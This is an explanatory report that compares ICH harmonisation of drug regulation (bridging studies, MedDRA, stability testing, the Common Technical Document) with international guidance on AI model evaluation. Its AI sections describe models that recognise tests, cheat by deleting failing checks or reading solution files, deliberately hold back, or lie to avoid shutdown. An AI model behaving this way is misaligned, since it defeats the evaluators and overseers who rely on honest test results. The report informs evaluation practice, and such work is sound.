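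Under E5, an authority first asks whether the foreign trials would satisfy its own requirements if its own population had taken part. If so, it asks whether the drug is likely to behave differently in local patients. This is less likely when the drug's effect hardly changes with small differences in dose, the body clears it by several routes, and it rarely interacts with other medicines. A drug that only one enzyme breaks down is riskier, because populations differ in how many people have a slow version of the enzyme. The gap between a useful dose and a harmful one also matters. The US label for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, for example, recommends a lower starting dose for Asian patients, whose blood levels of the drug were about twice as high in studies.

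If doubts remain, the authority can ask for a bridging study, a smaller study in the new population that shows whether the foreign results apply there. If the main concern is how the body handles a familiar kind of drug, measuring drug levels and a short-term effect such as blood pressure may be enough. If doctors in the new region use different treatments alongside the drug, or have little experience with drugs of that type, the authority may want a randomised trial comparing several doses.

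Suppose that trials abroad found that 10, 20 and 40 mg of a drug lowered blood pressure by 4, 8 and 10 points, and a bridging study of 150 local patients finds reductions of 4, 8 and 9 points at the same doses. The authority can reasonably use the large foreign trials as evidence that the drug prevents strokes, which a study of 150 patients is too small to show. If 10 mg has the effect locally that 20 mg had abroad, the foreign results may still apply at half the dose. If higher doses have no additional effect in local patients, the authority probably needs another full trial.

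A bridging study is much worse at detecting rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one local patient in 1,000, a study of 150 people has only about a 14% chance of including a case. The authority has to rely on the foreign safety data for such harms, or monitor patients after approval.

E5 is much less exact than Q1. It lists what an authority should consider but sets no numerical threshold for when a drug needs a bridging study. Two authorities could apply it conscientiously to the same trials and reach different decisions. For a relying authority, the guideline is mainly useful as a list of questions about the foreign review. In the earlier example of patients who also take HIV treatment, the authority would look for studies of how the two treatments interact, and could ask the company for one if there were none.

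### Making trials comparable

A relying authority also has to know how the company carried out its trials. ICH's E6 guideline on good clinical practice includes rules on patients' consent, ethical review, the duties of the company and the doctors, and the records they must keep. If a reviewer questions a result, inspectors should be able to trace it to an individual patient's records. ICH adopted the current version, E6(R3), in January 2025.

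An annex followed in June 2026. According to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, it covers trials that people take part in partly from home, trials built into ordinary medical care, and data from sources such as health records. Such trials may resemble everyday treatment more closely, but their data are often less uniform. Two well-conducted trials can also measure different things. One may follow patients for six months and count heart attacks, while another follows them for three years and counts deaths.

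To notice such differences, an assessor reads the trial protocol, the plan that the company writes before the trial starts. Companies have traditionally arranged protocols in their own ways, so even the main outcome could be hard to find. In November 2025 ICH adopted M11, an electronic template for protocols (RQA, *ICH Assembly Meeting, Singapore*, 2025). Protocols that follow it have the same headings in the same order, so an assessor can put two side by side and see that one excluded patients with kidney disease and the other didn't. M11 doesn't specify which patients a company should exclude. It may also take years to affect the reviews that small authorities read, since many of the trials behind those reviews began before ICH adopted it.

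Results also need to use the same term for the same condition. Suppose nine people taking a new drug have a heart attack, compared with three taking a placebo. Doctors report four of the nine as "heart attack", three as "myocardial infarction" and two as "coronary thrombosis with infarct". An analyst who counts each phrase separately finds no group larger than four and may miss the problem.

ICH's medical dictionary, MedDRA, exists to prevent this. Trained staff match what the doctor wrote to one of its many detailed terms, and the dictionary links that term to a preferred term, in this case "myocardial infarction". Preferred terms belong to broader groups, the broadest of which are categories such as heart disorders. This lets a reviewer count the same event across trials from different countries and languages.

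MedDRA can't correct a vague or mistaken report. If a doctor writes only "chest pain", the coder shouldn't record it as a heart attack, so a hospital that investigates chest pain thoroughly will report more heart attacks than one that doesn't. But without agreed terms, two regulators could count the same patients and get different totals, even if the company had followed E6 carefully.

### Different readings of the same guideline

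Critics object that regulators interpret the same ICH guideline differently, so a foreign reader learns less from a reference to it than it seems. There is good evidence that interpretations differ, but it consists mostly of individual cases and doesn't show how often the differences change a decision.

Some of the trouble comes from loose wording. Ermer, a specialist in drug analysis, complained that the draft of Q1 allows extra extrapolation when data show "little or no change" without defining "little". One regulator may regard a loss of half a percentage point as little change and accept a shelf life of 24 months without a statistical analysis. Another may see it as a real trend and allow only 18 months unless the company does the analysis. The revision also replaces several stability guidelines with one text. According to RAPS, the draft is five times as long as the main guideline it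 replaces, so it probably covers more questions, but a small authority also has more to learn.

National law accounts for other differences. ICH's guideline Q12 covers changes to medicines after approval, such as a new manufacturing step. Citeline's *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes* reports that critics initially called it incompatible with the law in some ICH regions, including the European Union. Another guideline, E2D(R1), covers side effects after approval. In it, ICH notes where local requirements may vary and refers companies to the local regulator, according to ECA Academy's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on Safety Data Management reaches Step 4*. A company that follows the guideline exactly may still have to report the same case differently in two countries.

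Regulators also adopt guidelines at different times. In May 2026 the Egyptian Drug Authority issued a notice, *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026), that covered the old stability series and left conditions for hot climates to the regions. ICH replaced that series six months later. Until all regulators have switched, an assessor who reads "according to Q1" will also have to ask which version the reviewer meant.

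WHO's list of stability testing conditions shows how widely requirements vary between countries. At the same temperature of 30°C, Botswana tests at 50% humidity, Burkina Faso at 60%, Angola at 65%, Cameroon at 75% and Comoros at 80%. Of these conditions, the draft of Q1 includes only Angola's and Cameroon's among its standard ones. Local climate doesn't explain all such differences. The Gold Sheet's *WHO Revises Zone IV Stability Guideline* (2008) carried a report that regulators in developing economies were setting requirements that did not match their own climates, which made it harder for companies to use one set of data everywhere.

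These differences inconvenience companies, but many of them do little harm to reliance. An assessor in Botswana can see that the company tested at 75% humidity and conclude that the tablets, if they passed, should also survive at 50%. An assessor in Comoros can see that 75% is slightly below the local figure and decide whether that matters for this product and its packaging. Both can make these judgements because the report states the condition as a number. A reviewer's judgement that a tablet showed "little change" is harder to use, because the assessor can check it only if the company's measurements are in the report or the dossier.

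## Agreed ways of testing an AI model

AI testers have no guideline as specific as Q1. The closest is the guidance on automated evaluation that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. In an automated evaluation, a program or a second AI model grades the tested model's answers. The Network wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, testers outside the company that built the model, and assumes they will use existing tests instead of writing their own.

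The members had started with principles. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points from their December 2025 meeting in San Diego. Evaluators should state their objective before they start and choose test conditions to suit it. They should check their results for errors and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. The report should describe each evaluation separately and present the main findings so that a non-specialist can follow them. Evaluators should also estimate the uncertainty of their results, make their tests resemble real use, and consider how a model performs in other languages and cultures.

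Hardly any tester would object to these eight points, but two testers could follow all of them and still run very different tests. The members left open some questions whose answers would have made the tests more alike. They did not settle whether an evaluation needs a risk model, which is a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. They also did not settle what testers should do first when money is short, how much they should publish, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it. The AI Security Institute reports that the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes have since published essays on three of these questions, but each essay gives only one institute's view.

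The July guidance turns some of the principles into steps. It builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance covers roughly the first two and repeatedly refers evaluators to the draft for more detail. In early December 2026, NIST's list of news from CAISI included no final version. Much of the detail behind the international guidance is therefore in a voluntary American draft, which NIST can change without asking the other members.

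### The steps of an automated evaluation

An evaluator in Nairobi might want to know how well a new model finds security flaws in the code of mobile payment apps. The Network asks evaluators to settle the test's purpose first, because later choices depend on it. A bank that may buy the model to check its own code needs to know how the model usually performs, while a government worried about criminals needs to know how well the model can perform for a skilled user.

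The evaluator then defines the construct, the ability that the test should measure. "Good at security" is too vague. A usable definition might be that the model can identify the faulty line in 300 lines of code with one known flaw. This definition doesn't cover writing an attack that exploits the flaw, and the evaluator should say so.

Even when an ability is clearly defined, a test may measure something else. This problem is called construct validity. In a test of finding faulty code, for example, a model can score well by looking for programmers' comments such as "fix this later" if they happen to precede most of the faulty lines. The Network therefore wants evaluators to explain why the tasks represent the ability, compare the test with similar ones, and read some of the test items.

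Most evaluators will choose from public tests, known as benchmarks. If every leading model scores 98% on a benchmark, testers call it saturated, and it is of little use for comparing those models. The developer may also have trained the model on the test items. A model that can solve 60% of unfamiliar items but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test will score 68%. Keeping the items private reduces this risk. NIST launched a voluntary programme in 2026 that tests models on such "blind" data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But foreign officials can't inspect private items either, so they have to trust the tester's description of them.

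The protocol is the full set of procedures, from the wording of the prompts to the scoring. The Network says evaluators should always score the models they compare in the same way. Its guidance is more flexible about how the models produce their answers, and permits evaluators to give every model the same prompt or to give each model the prompt that suits it best, depending on the purpose. Using the same prompt gives an advantage to any model that it happens to suit. Choosing the best prompt for each model produces scores closer to what each can do, but those scores also depend on how hard the tester looked for a good prompt.

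The evaluator must also decide whether a machine can do the marking. A program can easily check a line number, but judging an explanation of the flaw takes a person or a second AI model. The Network warns that automation can lead testers to favour whatever is easy to score. If an AI model does the marking, the evaluator should compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample.

Before the full test, the evaluator runs a few items to find mistakes in the set-up. During the test, they keep complete logs of what the model and the AI judge wrote, and record the model version, the settings and the version of the test code. Reading the logs can change how the evaluator interprets a score. If the logs show that the Nairobi model refused 30 of 200 items because they looked like requests for help with hacking, its score reflects its caution as well as its ability.

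### Tuning on some items and scoring on others

Elicitation involves trying different prompts and settings, and this can inflate a score even if the tester is honest. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 items. In fact the prompts are equally good, and with any of them the model has an even chance on each item. Their scores will still differ by luck, and the best score will on average be about

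$$p + c\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the model's true success rate, *n* the number of items, and *c* a number that grows with the number of prompts. For 20 prompts *c* is about 1.87, so the best one will score about 63%. An evaluator who reported that figure would overstate the model's ability by 13 percentage points. On 50 new items, the same prompt would score about 50%.

The Network calls reusing items in this way one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing a test into three sets that share no items:

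- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which the evaluator uses to see how the model responds.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the choices are final.

Dividing a benchmark this way leaves few items for the final score. The evaluation set from a 100-item test might contain 25 items, and a score of 50% on those has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The Network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of items can keep a larger share for the final score. Two institutes that divide the same benchmark differently will also base their final scores on different items. The guidance tells them to document the division but doesn't provide a common one.

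It treats most test settings in the same way:

| Setting | How it can change the score | What the Network asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Unclear wording can hide an ability | A record of each change and its effect |
| Randomness of the output | The same question can get different answers | The setting, with reasons |
| Reasoning effort | More effort usually improves results and costs more | The setting, chosen to suit the purpose |
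| Attempts per item | More attempts give more chances to succeed | The number, and how the tester combined them |
| Provider that runs the model | Some run a compressed version or one that can read less text | The provider and any known details |
| Safeguards | Refusals can hide an ability | Whether they were on or off, and why |

For stability tests, Q1 gives values such as 25°C and 60% humidity. The Network gives no values for these settings. Lasting values would be hard to choose, since a limit that is generous for this year's models may be too low for next year's. But a reader who learns only that a tester followed the guidance can't infer the test conditions, whereas the assessor in Zambia could infer them from a reference to Q1. The reader has to find them in the tester's report. If the report states them, its results can be useful even to someone who would have chosen different conditions,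 just as an assessor in Botswana can use results from a test at 75% humidity.

The same answers can produce very different scores depending on how the tester combines repeated attempts, which such a report may state in a single line. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any item on a single attempt, and the tester allows five independent attempts. Averaging the attempts gives a score of 30%. Counting an item as solved if any attempt succeeds gives about 83%, and requiring a majority to succeed gives about 16%.

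### Evidence that the guidance leaves out

The Network excludes several kinds of testing from its guidance:

- agentic evaluations, in which the model uses tools and takes many steps to complete a task
- safeguard tests
- propensity evaluations
- assessments that need a specialist to judge the work
- human uplift studies

It also excludes the interpretation of results. But much of the evidence governments want about dangerous capabilities comes from the kinds of testing it excludes. A written exam can show that a model knows how cyberattacks work, but a government also needs to know whether the model can carry one out, whether its safeguards would prevent that, and how much it would help a beginner.

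Published government tests reflect this. In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two agentic tests. In ExploitBench, testers give the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and record how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other test used the 32-step company network on which the British institute had tested Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

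Guidance is least complete for testing agents. The Network says that many of its practices apply, and for the rest it refers evaluators to the NIST draft, an example protocol from the research organisation METR, and academic papers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises testers to use the system with the same access as its users, reproduce its tools and memory faithfully, and isolate the test so that it can't affect live services. It also advises them to score how an agent reached its result, because an agent can book the right flight and still send the passenger's passport number to the wrong person. The institute admits that results from such tests are difficult to compare across deployments. After the July meeting in Seoul, the Network planned to work on further guidance, particularly on agents, according to the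 AI Security Institute.

For uplift studies, the Network points to suggestions from the research organisation RAND. NIST published its own draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026, with comments open until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST has also added to CAISI's abbreviation, which is now CAISSI. Common methods would help a lot because uplift depends on the comparison group. If 30% of beginners complete a laboratory task with a model's help, 20% with an internet search, and 5% with only a textbook, the uplift is 10 percentage points over the search and 25 over the textbook. An official comparing two foreign studies that used different comparison groups could mistake that difference for a difference between models.

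The Network names no outside guidance for safeguard tests or propensity evaluations. For safeguards, it asks only that evaluators running other tests record whether the safeguards were on and describe any attempts to get past them. That is too little to compare safeguard tests, because "nobody broke through" may mean that three specialists tried for a month or that one person tried for an afternoon. Propensity results also depend heavily on the situation. A model that never lies about a missed deadline may lie when telling the truth would get it shut down, so a rate of deception means little without a description of the scenarios.

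Evaluators get slightly more help with specialist judgement. The Singapore institute advises them to find subject experts, and the Network refers to British work on marking schemes for long answers. But two biologists can apply the same scheme and disagree about whether a laboratory plan would work.

For a government that relies on foreign tests, the most serious omission from the Network's guidance may be how to interpret the results. An official who reads that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 will find nothing there on how worried to be. The third part of NIST's draft covers analysis and reporting, and NIST's *New Report* adds advice on statistical models. The Singapore institute suggests identifying failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and otherwise comparing a system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same work. That is sensible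 advice for a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot, but a government would still have to decide which failures are unacceptable when the danger is an attack on a hospital or a bank.

### How the set-up changes the result

The Network's members have run several joint tests, partly to learn where their methods differ. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise, published in February 2025, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third exercise, published that July, which tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests, according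 to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Agents in the third exercise could mishandle sensitive data during ordinary work, but automated and human markers might disagree about whether they had, because people interpret a task and its context differently. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* gives this marking problem as one reason for a follow-up with South Korea.

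The follow-up is more informative about comparability, because each institute built its own version of the same test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes 12 everyday tasks, such as preparing handover notes for a new employee without passing on private information. The institutes agreed on the main features of the agent and on the scoring criteria, then built two separate environments, each with a second AI model playing the user. In the Korean version, the agent had to decide to consult this simulated user, as it would decide to open a file. In the Singaporean version, the software alternated turns between the agent and the simulated user. An agent that rarely asks questions could plausibly do worse in the Korean version, even though the task is the same.

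None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. The institutes deliberately kept the differences between their environments so that they could observe the same problem under different conditions. This helps show whether a general finding holds across different set-ups, but it does little to explain a gap between two scores, because the tools, the simulated user and other details all changed at once. To measure the effect of the simulated user, an institute would have to change only that.

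The two institutes also had to decide what to do when an agent never reached the risky part of a task. Suppose one agent has ten opportunities to leak data and leaks twice. Another fails early in most tasks, has only two opportunities, and doesn't leak. If testers count only the opportunities that arose, the agents score 80% and 100% for safety, although the second has hardly faced the risk. Baek and colleagues therefore also tracked how often a safety criterion did not apply. They made the criteria as factual as they could. For example, they asked whether any email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) instead of whether it contained "sensitive information". The automated judge still sometimes interpreted the criteria differently from people.

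*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, summarises more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same agent often got different results when it repeated a task under identical conditions. Agents often handled technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond, but could fail when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers call these findings preliminary. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more reliable.

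The average score does not show this kind of inconsistency. An agent that always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100 scores 70%, and so does one that has a 70% chance on every task. The first agent's owner can keep it away from the 30 tasks it fails, while the second agent has only about a 17% chance of completing any given task five times in a row. The Princeton researchers therefore ran each task five times and urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also found errors in the answer key of a well-known customer-service benchmark. After they removed the faulty items, nearly all the agents appeared better at predicting their own mistakes. If one institute used the original benchmark and another used the corrected version, they could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

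The Kimi K3 assessment shows how several of these choices affect one comparison. NIST reports that the testers gave Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the company network, the same limit the British institute had used for Mythos Preview. This makes the step counts easier to compare, but Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a larger limit could change the models' order. The testers ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability therefore uses only ExploitBench, while the estimates for other models use more tasks.

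The testers also switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models, which are on in the publicly available versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. The results are therefore a fair guide to which model is most capable, but an ordinary customer of an American company would probably get less help than they suggest. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and the best model did so seven times. A report that recorded only whether a model had ever succeeded would make the two look equal.

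The company that runs a model can affect the result without the tester noticing. To save memory, the company may store the model's internal numbers less precisely or limit how much text the model can read. The Network suggests checking a few early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This should catch a badly configured copy, but it uses the developer's figures to check the independent tester. A tester who keeps adjusting the set-up until the figures match may copy the developer's mistakes.

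A relying government with a small technical team could do something similar itself by repeating a sample of the foreign tasks in its own language and with its own tools, much as ICH's bridging studies check foreign trial results in local patients. If the model performs about as well, the larger foreign test becomes more useful. A small sample would still be unlikely to reveal rare failures.

### When a model recognises the test

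A tablet in a storage chamber deteriorates as it would in a pharmacy at the same temperature and humidity, but an AI model may behave differently if its instructions contain clues that it is being tested. Such clues include a company with an implausible name or an email account containing only five messages. The Network treats this as a threat to external validity, because real users rarely provide such clues.

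If a model may have recognised a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Recognition also makes two institutes' results harder to compare. Suppose one institute finds that a model deceives its user in 1% of runs and another finds 6%. The second institute may have used more tempting scenarios, or the first may have used less realistic ones that the model recognised. The institutes can't tell which from the scores alone. Recognition is less of a problem in tests of maximum ability, where the tester wants the model to try its hardest, unless the model deliberately holds back.

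Testers can try to remove the clues that reveal a test. Baek and colleagues disguised the local addresses and file paths in their simulated offices and could adjust dates to fit the story, but they still saw behaviour that suggested the agents knew about the simulation. Testers can also report how often a model mentions being tested, as the Network recommends. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers have no settled way to measure this. A model that rarely mentions tests may suspect them less often than other models do, or it may just put less of its reasoning into words.

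### When a model cheats

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. The Network's examples include looking up the answers online, deleting a check that the model's code has failed, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. Testers of medicines have to watch for cheating by people, but not by the product they are testing.

Scores are hard to compare unless testers treat cheating in the same way. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating. Its score is 70% if the tester counts every pass, 50% if the tester counts the cheating as failure, and 62.5% if the tester discards those 20 runs. A second model that passes 60 tasks without cheating scores higher than the first only if the tester counts cheating as failure. A tester can't use the cheating rate from one test to correct a score from another, because each test offers different opportunities to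 cheat.

Preventing cheating can change what a test measures. Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up the answers, but it also removes a tool that the model would have in normal use. In a cybersecurity test, it isn't always clear what counts as cheating. A model that breaks into the target by a route the testers overlooked has shown a skill that a real attacker would value. But a model that reads the answer from the testers' own files may have succeeded only because the testers failed to protect them.

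The Network recommends using AI scanners to search transcripts for cheating and having people check a sample of their findings. It also asks evaluators to consider repeating the affected runs, but it doesn't specify how to score a run in which the model cheated.

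## The Common Technical Document as one format for the evidence

An assessor needs to know both how a drug should be tested and where to find the results in the company's dossier. Their location used to depend on where the company applied. Japan required a summary called the GAIYO, Europe required expert reports and summary tables, and the United States had its own application format. A company applying in all three regions therefore had to compile different dossiers from the same trials. ICH designed the Common Technical Document (CTD) to replace these with a single dossier.

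### The five modules

ICH sets out the arrangement in guideline M4, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published as *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (EMA, 2021).

| Module | Contents | Same format in every region? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application forms, the proposed label and other regional documents | No |
| 2 | Overviews and summaries of Modules 3 to 5 | Yes |
| 3 | Quality: what the product is, and how the company makes, tests and stores it | Yes |
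| 4 | Reports of non-clinical studies | Yes |
| 5 | Reports of studies in people | Yes |

ICH's diagram of the modules labels Module 1 "Not part of the CTD", because each authority decides what goes in it. The other four should be acceptable everywhere in the same format, and ICH recommends a typeface for them, as well as margins that fit both European and American paper. But they still contain some regional material. Section 3.2.R of Module 3, for example, is for quality information that a particular region requires.

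The section numbers are probably the most useful part for a foreign reader. In every company's dossier, section 3.2.P.8 covers the stability of the finished product, so an assessor in Botswana can find it without learning how that company organises its files.

### One trial result from summary to patient records

Suppose a company reports that its heart failure tablet reduces hospital admissions by a fifth. In EMA's *M4E(R2)* (2016), the guideline for the clinical parts of the CTD, ICH separates the company's interpretation of its trials from the facts. The interpretation goes in the clinical overview, which is usually about 30 pages long, and the facts go in a longer clinical summary. The full trial reports are in Module 5. With invented results, an assessor could follow the claim like this:

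| Section | What it contains | What the assessor learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5.4, overview of efficacy | The company's analysis of the evidence | Admissions fell by 20%, but more patients left the trial early in the tablet group |
| 2.7.3, summary of clinical efficacy | The results in more detail | 180 of 1,000 patients on the tablet went to hospital, and 225 of 1,000 on placebo |
| 2.7.6, synopses of individual studies | A short account of each trial | The trial lasted a year and excluded people with severe kidney disease |
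| 5.3.5, reports of efficacy and safety studies | The full trial reports | 90 patients on the tablet and 50 on placebo left early, and the company counted them all as not admitted |
| 5.3.7, case report forms and patient listings | Individual patients' records | When each of them left, and how ill they were by then |

An assessor with little time could stop at the summary if nothing looked wrong, but here the patients who left early are a reason to read further. If all of them had later gone to hospital, the totals would be 270 on the tablet and 275 on placebo, and the benefit would almost disappear. That assumption is extreme, but the trial report and the patient listings may show whether these patients were already getting worse. The assessor can check this point thoroughly without reading the rest of Module 5.

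Cross-references make this kind of search possible. FDA recommends using one short identifier for each study throughout the application and giving the study's full title in a list of all clinical studies in section 5.2. FDA's *M4* (2004), a set of questions and answers agreed within ICH, includes the model reference "uncontrolled pneumonia study 101A (5.3.5.2)". From this, the reader can see what kind of study to expect and where to find the report.

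A relying authority can also use the foreign assessment report to decide which parts of the evidence to read. If the European reviewers accepted how the company accounted for patients who left the trial early, they may have explained why, and the assessor can compare their explanation with the trial report. If kidney disease is common among local patients, the assessor can check which patients the trial excluded, even if the European reviewers had no reason to dwell on the exclusions.

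But the company writes every layer of the dossier, so an assessor who reads only the overview relies on the company's own account of the evidence. That account is partly an argument for approval. Under M4E, the company should discuss unresolved issues and "explain why they should not be considered as barriers to approval".

ICH limits how selective that case can be. The company should consider all relevant data, positive or negative, and note any trials it stopped early. If it sets aside a trial that seems adequate and well controlled, it should explain why. An assessor needs only a few minutes to compare the trials in the overview with the full list in section 5.2. This would reveal a trial the company had played down, but not one it had left out of the dossier.

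### The electronic version

Companies can submit the CTD on paper or electronically, as the eCTD, in which each document is a file with a fixed place in the hierarchy. A company that changes a tablet's packaging can replace the files concerned and leave the rest unchanged. To make this possible, ICH wants the company to divide its material into files the same way for as long as it maintains the dossier.

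M4 covers two versions of the eCTD, 3.2.2 and 4. According to *As eCTD 4.0 Adoption Inches Forward* (Loebel, 2026), version 4 makes it easier to use a document in several applications and adds unique identifiers for cross-references. If two authorities received a file with the same identifier, they could in principle confirm quickly that they were reading the same document.

The eCTD gives each file a standard place, but an assessor still has to find information inside the file. Katie Duncan assessed drug quality at FDA and now works for the drug company GSK. She writes in Pharmaceutical Online's *ICH M4Q(R2) And M16 Modernize The CTD For Digital Submissions* (2026) that she spent a large part of her review time locating data and copying it from PDF files into her own report. Many of the questions she and her colleagues sent to companies arose because they couldn't find something or because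 two sections seemed inconsistent.

This is one person's recollection, and FDA assessors do full reviews, which use more of the dossier than reliance usually does. But if trained FDA staff had trouble finding data in a standard dossier, staff at a small authority probably have trouble too.

### A new layout for the quality part

ICH is redesigning the quality sections, partly to deal with this problem. FDA's *M4Q(R2) The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals*, the draft that ICH endorsed on 14 May 2025, makes Module 2.3 the basis for the regulator's assessment and Module 3 a store of supporting data. For each material, from the drug substance to the finished product, the company uses the same four headings: description, manufacture, control and storage.

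In the earlier example of a European tablet in Cameroon, the assessor could then find information on the tablet's shelf life at three levels, all under "storage". Section 2.3.3, which ICH calls core quality information, states the shelf life and the storage conditions. Section 2.3.4 summarises the stability studies, including the temperature and humidity of the tests, and explains why they justify the claim. Section 3.2 contains the individual results.

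Section 2.3.3 could also help an authority confirm that the product it is reviewing is the same one the reference authority assessed. The section must contain everything the company has to keep up to date after approval, including the specifications and the manufacturing process. An assessor could start by comparing this section in the two authorities' dossiers.

A second guideline, M16, will define a data standard for the same information. Duncan describes M4Q(R2) as the blueprint for the submission and M16 as the means of packaging and exchanging its contents electronically. With both in place, software could extract a shelf life directly from a dossier, so assessors would not have to copy it from a PDF.

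The redesign is late. In their joint work plan, the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA) and three partner organisations expected ICH to adopt M4Q(R2) in June 2026 (ICMRA, 2024). EMA published 145 pages of comments on the draft in February 2026 (*ICH M4Q(R2): List of comments published*, 2026). RAPS still listed the guideline as work in progress after ICH's June meeting, and Duncan described it as unfinished in late September.

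The next date is uncertain too. RAPS's *Industry calls for synchronized implementation of ICH M4Q(R2)* (2026) reported in March that the guideline was supposed to take effect for new products in June 2027. The software company Docuvera, in *What ICH M4Q(R2) Demands From Your CMC Content Architecture*, gives June 2027 as ICH's target for adopting it. If Docuvera is right, most regulators will probably start using the new layout after June 2027.

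PhRMA, which represents drug companies in the United States, has asked regulators to switch at the same time so that companies don't have to maintain two versions of each dossier. Relying authorities would also benefit from a simultaneous switch. If Europe switches first, a European assessment report might refer to section 2.3.4 while the dossier in Cameroon still has the old numbering. ICH issued a document in January 2026 that maps the old structure to the new one, according to RQA's *ICH Expert Working Groups issue updated technical documents for three guidelines* (2026). This should help, but assessors may need it for years, because regulators have not decided when companies must convert the dossiers of medicines already on the market.

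### Common headings with different contents

M4 states that it "is not intended to indicate what studies are required". To decide which studies to run, a company consults other ICH guidelines, such as Q1 for stability, and each region's requirements. The 2004 questions and answers explain that two dossiers in the common format may therefore differ in content. The CTD also doesn't specify which language a company should use or whether a generic drug application needs clinical summaries.

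Two dossiers for the heart failure tablet could both follow the CTD fully and include a section 5.3.5, but only one might contain a trial against the treatment most patients already take, because only one regulator asked for it.

The common format makes it easier to notice what is missing. An assessor who wants a trial comparing the drug with the existing treatment knows where the report would be and can see if it isn't there. Without a standard layout, the assessor might have to search the whole dossier before concluding that the trial didn't exist. Under M4E, the company should also say in its overview if it has no comparison with an especially relevant treatment or no information on some groups of patients.

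Some authorities ask companies to summarise quality information in extra templates, on top of the common format. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations objects to this in a position paper, arguing that Module 2.3 should be enough for new medicines (IFPMA (2023)). When an authority relies on a foreign review, IFPMA wants it to focus on the company's declaration that the product is the same and on any differences the company has identified.

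IFPMA's members have to fill in these templates, so they have an interest in the matter, but the objection is reasonable. Each additional summary is another place where a number can be wrong or out of date. However, the company's declaration is weaker evidence of sameness than a check by the authority, and a short summary in a familiar layout may make such a check feasible for a small staff.

Regulators can't tell from standard section numbers alone whether two dossiers describe the same product. Companies may sell a drug under different names, and dossiers may list the same factory under different addresses. ICMRA and its partners are therefore studying which products, applications and factories need a common identifier before one regulator can rely on another's report. They are considering geographical coordinates as the identifier for factories.

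### How regulators write their own reports

The CTD applies only to what the company submits, so a regulator could receive a well-organised dossier and still write an assessment report that nobody outside the agency could follow.

European assessors avoid this partly by using the structure of the company's dossier. Under EMA's *Guidance document on the content of the Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2017), which covers quality, the report mostly follows the order of the CTD, and its main headings include the CTD numbers. (The rapporteur leads EMA's assessment of an application.) Assessors should say which part of the dossier each piece of information came from. They should also include enough detail for other experts on EMA's committee to carry out a second assessment, which is close to what a relying authority needs.

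EMA also wants readers to be able to tell the company's data from the assessor's opinion. Assessors can present the data first and comment under a separate heading, or write mainly their own views and attach the company's summary. A newer EMA template, the *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report*, lets the company fill in the factual sections before the rapporteur adds comments. This should reduce the copying that Duncan complained about. But a foreign reader then has to remember that the company may have written the factual account, and look in the comments for signs that the rapporteur checked it.

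Regulators have begun to share templates internationally. In November 2017 the International Generic Drug Regulators Programme released guidance on writing quality assessment reports, according to FDAnews' *IGDRP Publishes Guidance for Quality Assessment Reports of Active Substances* (2017). ICMRA's work plan lists four such tools, now under the International Pharmaceutical Regulators Programme: two guides for assessors and two report templates, one of them for a full dossier.

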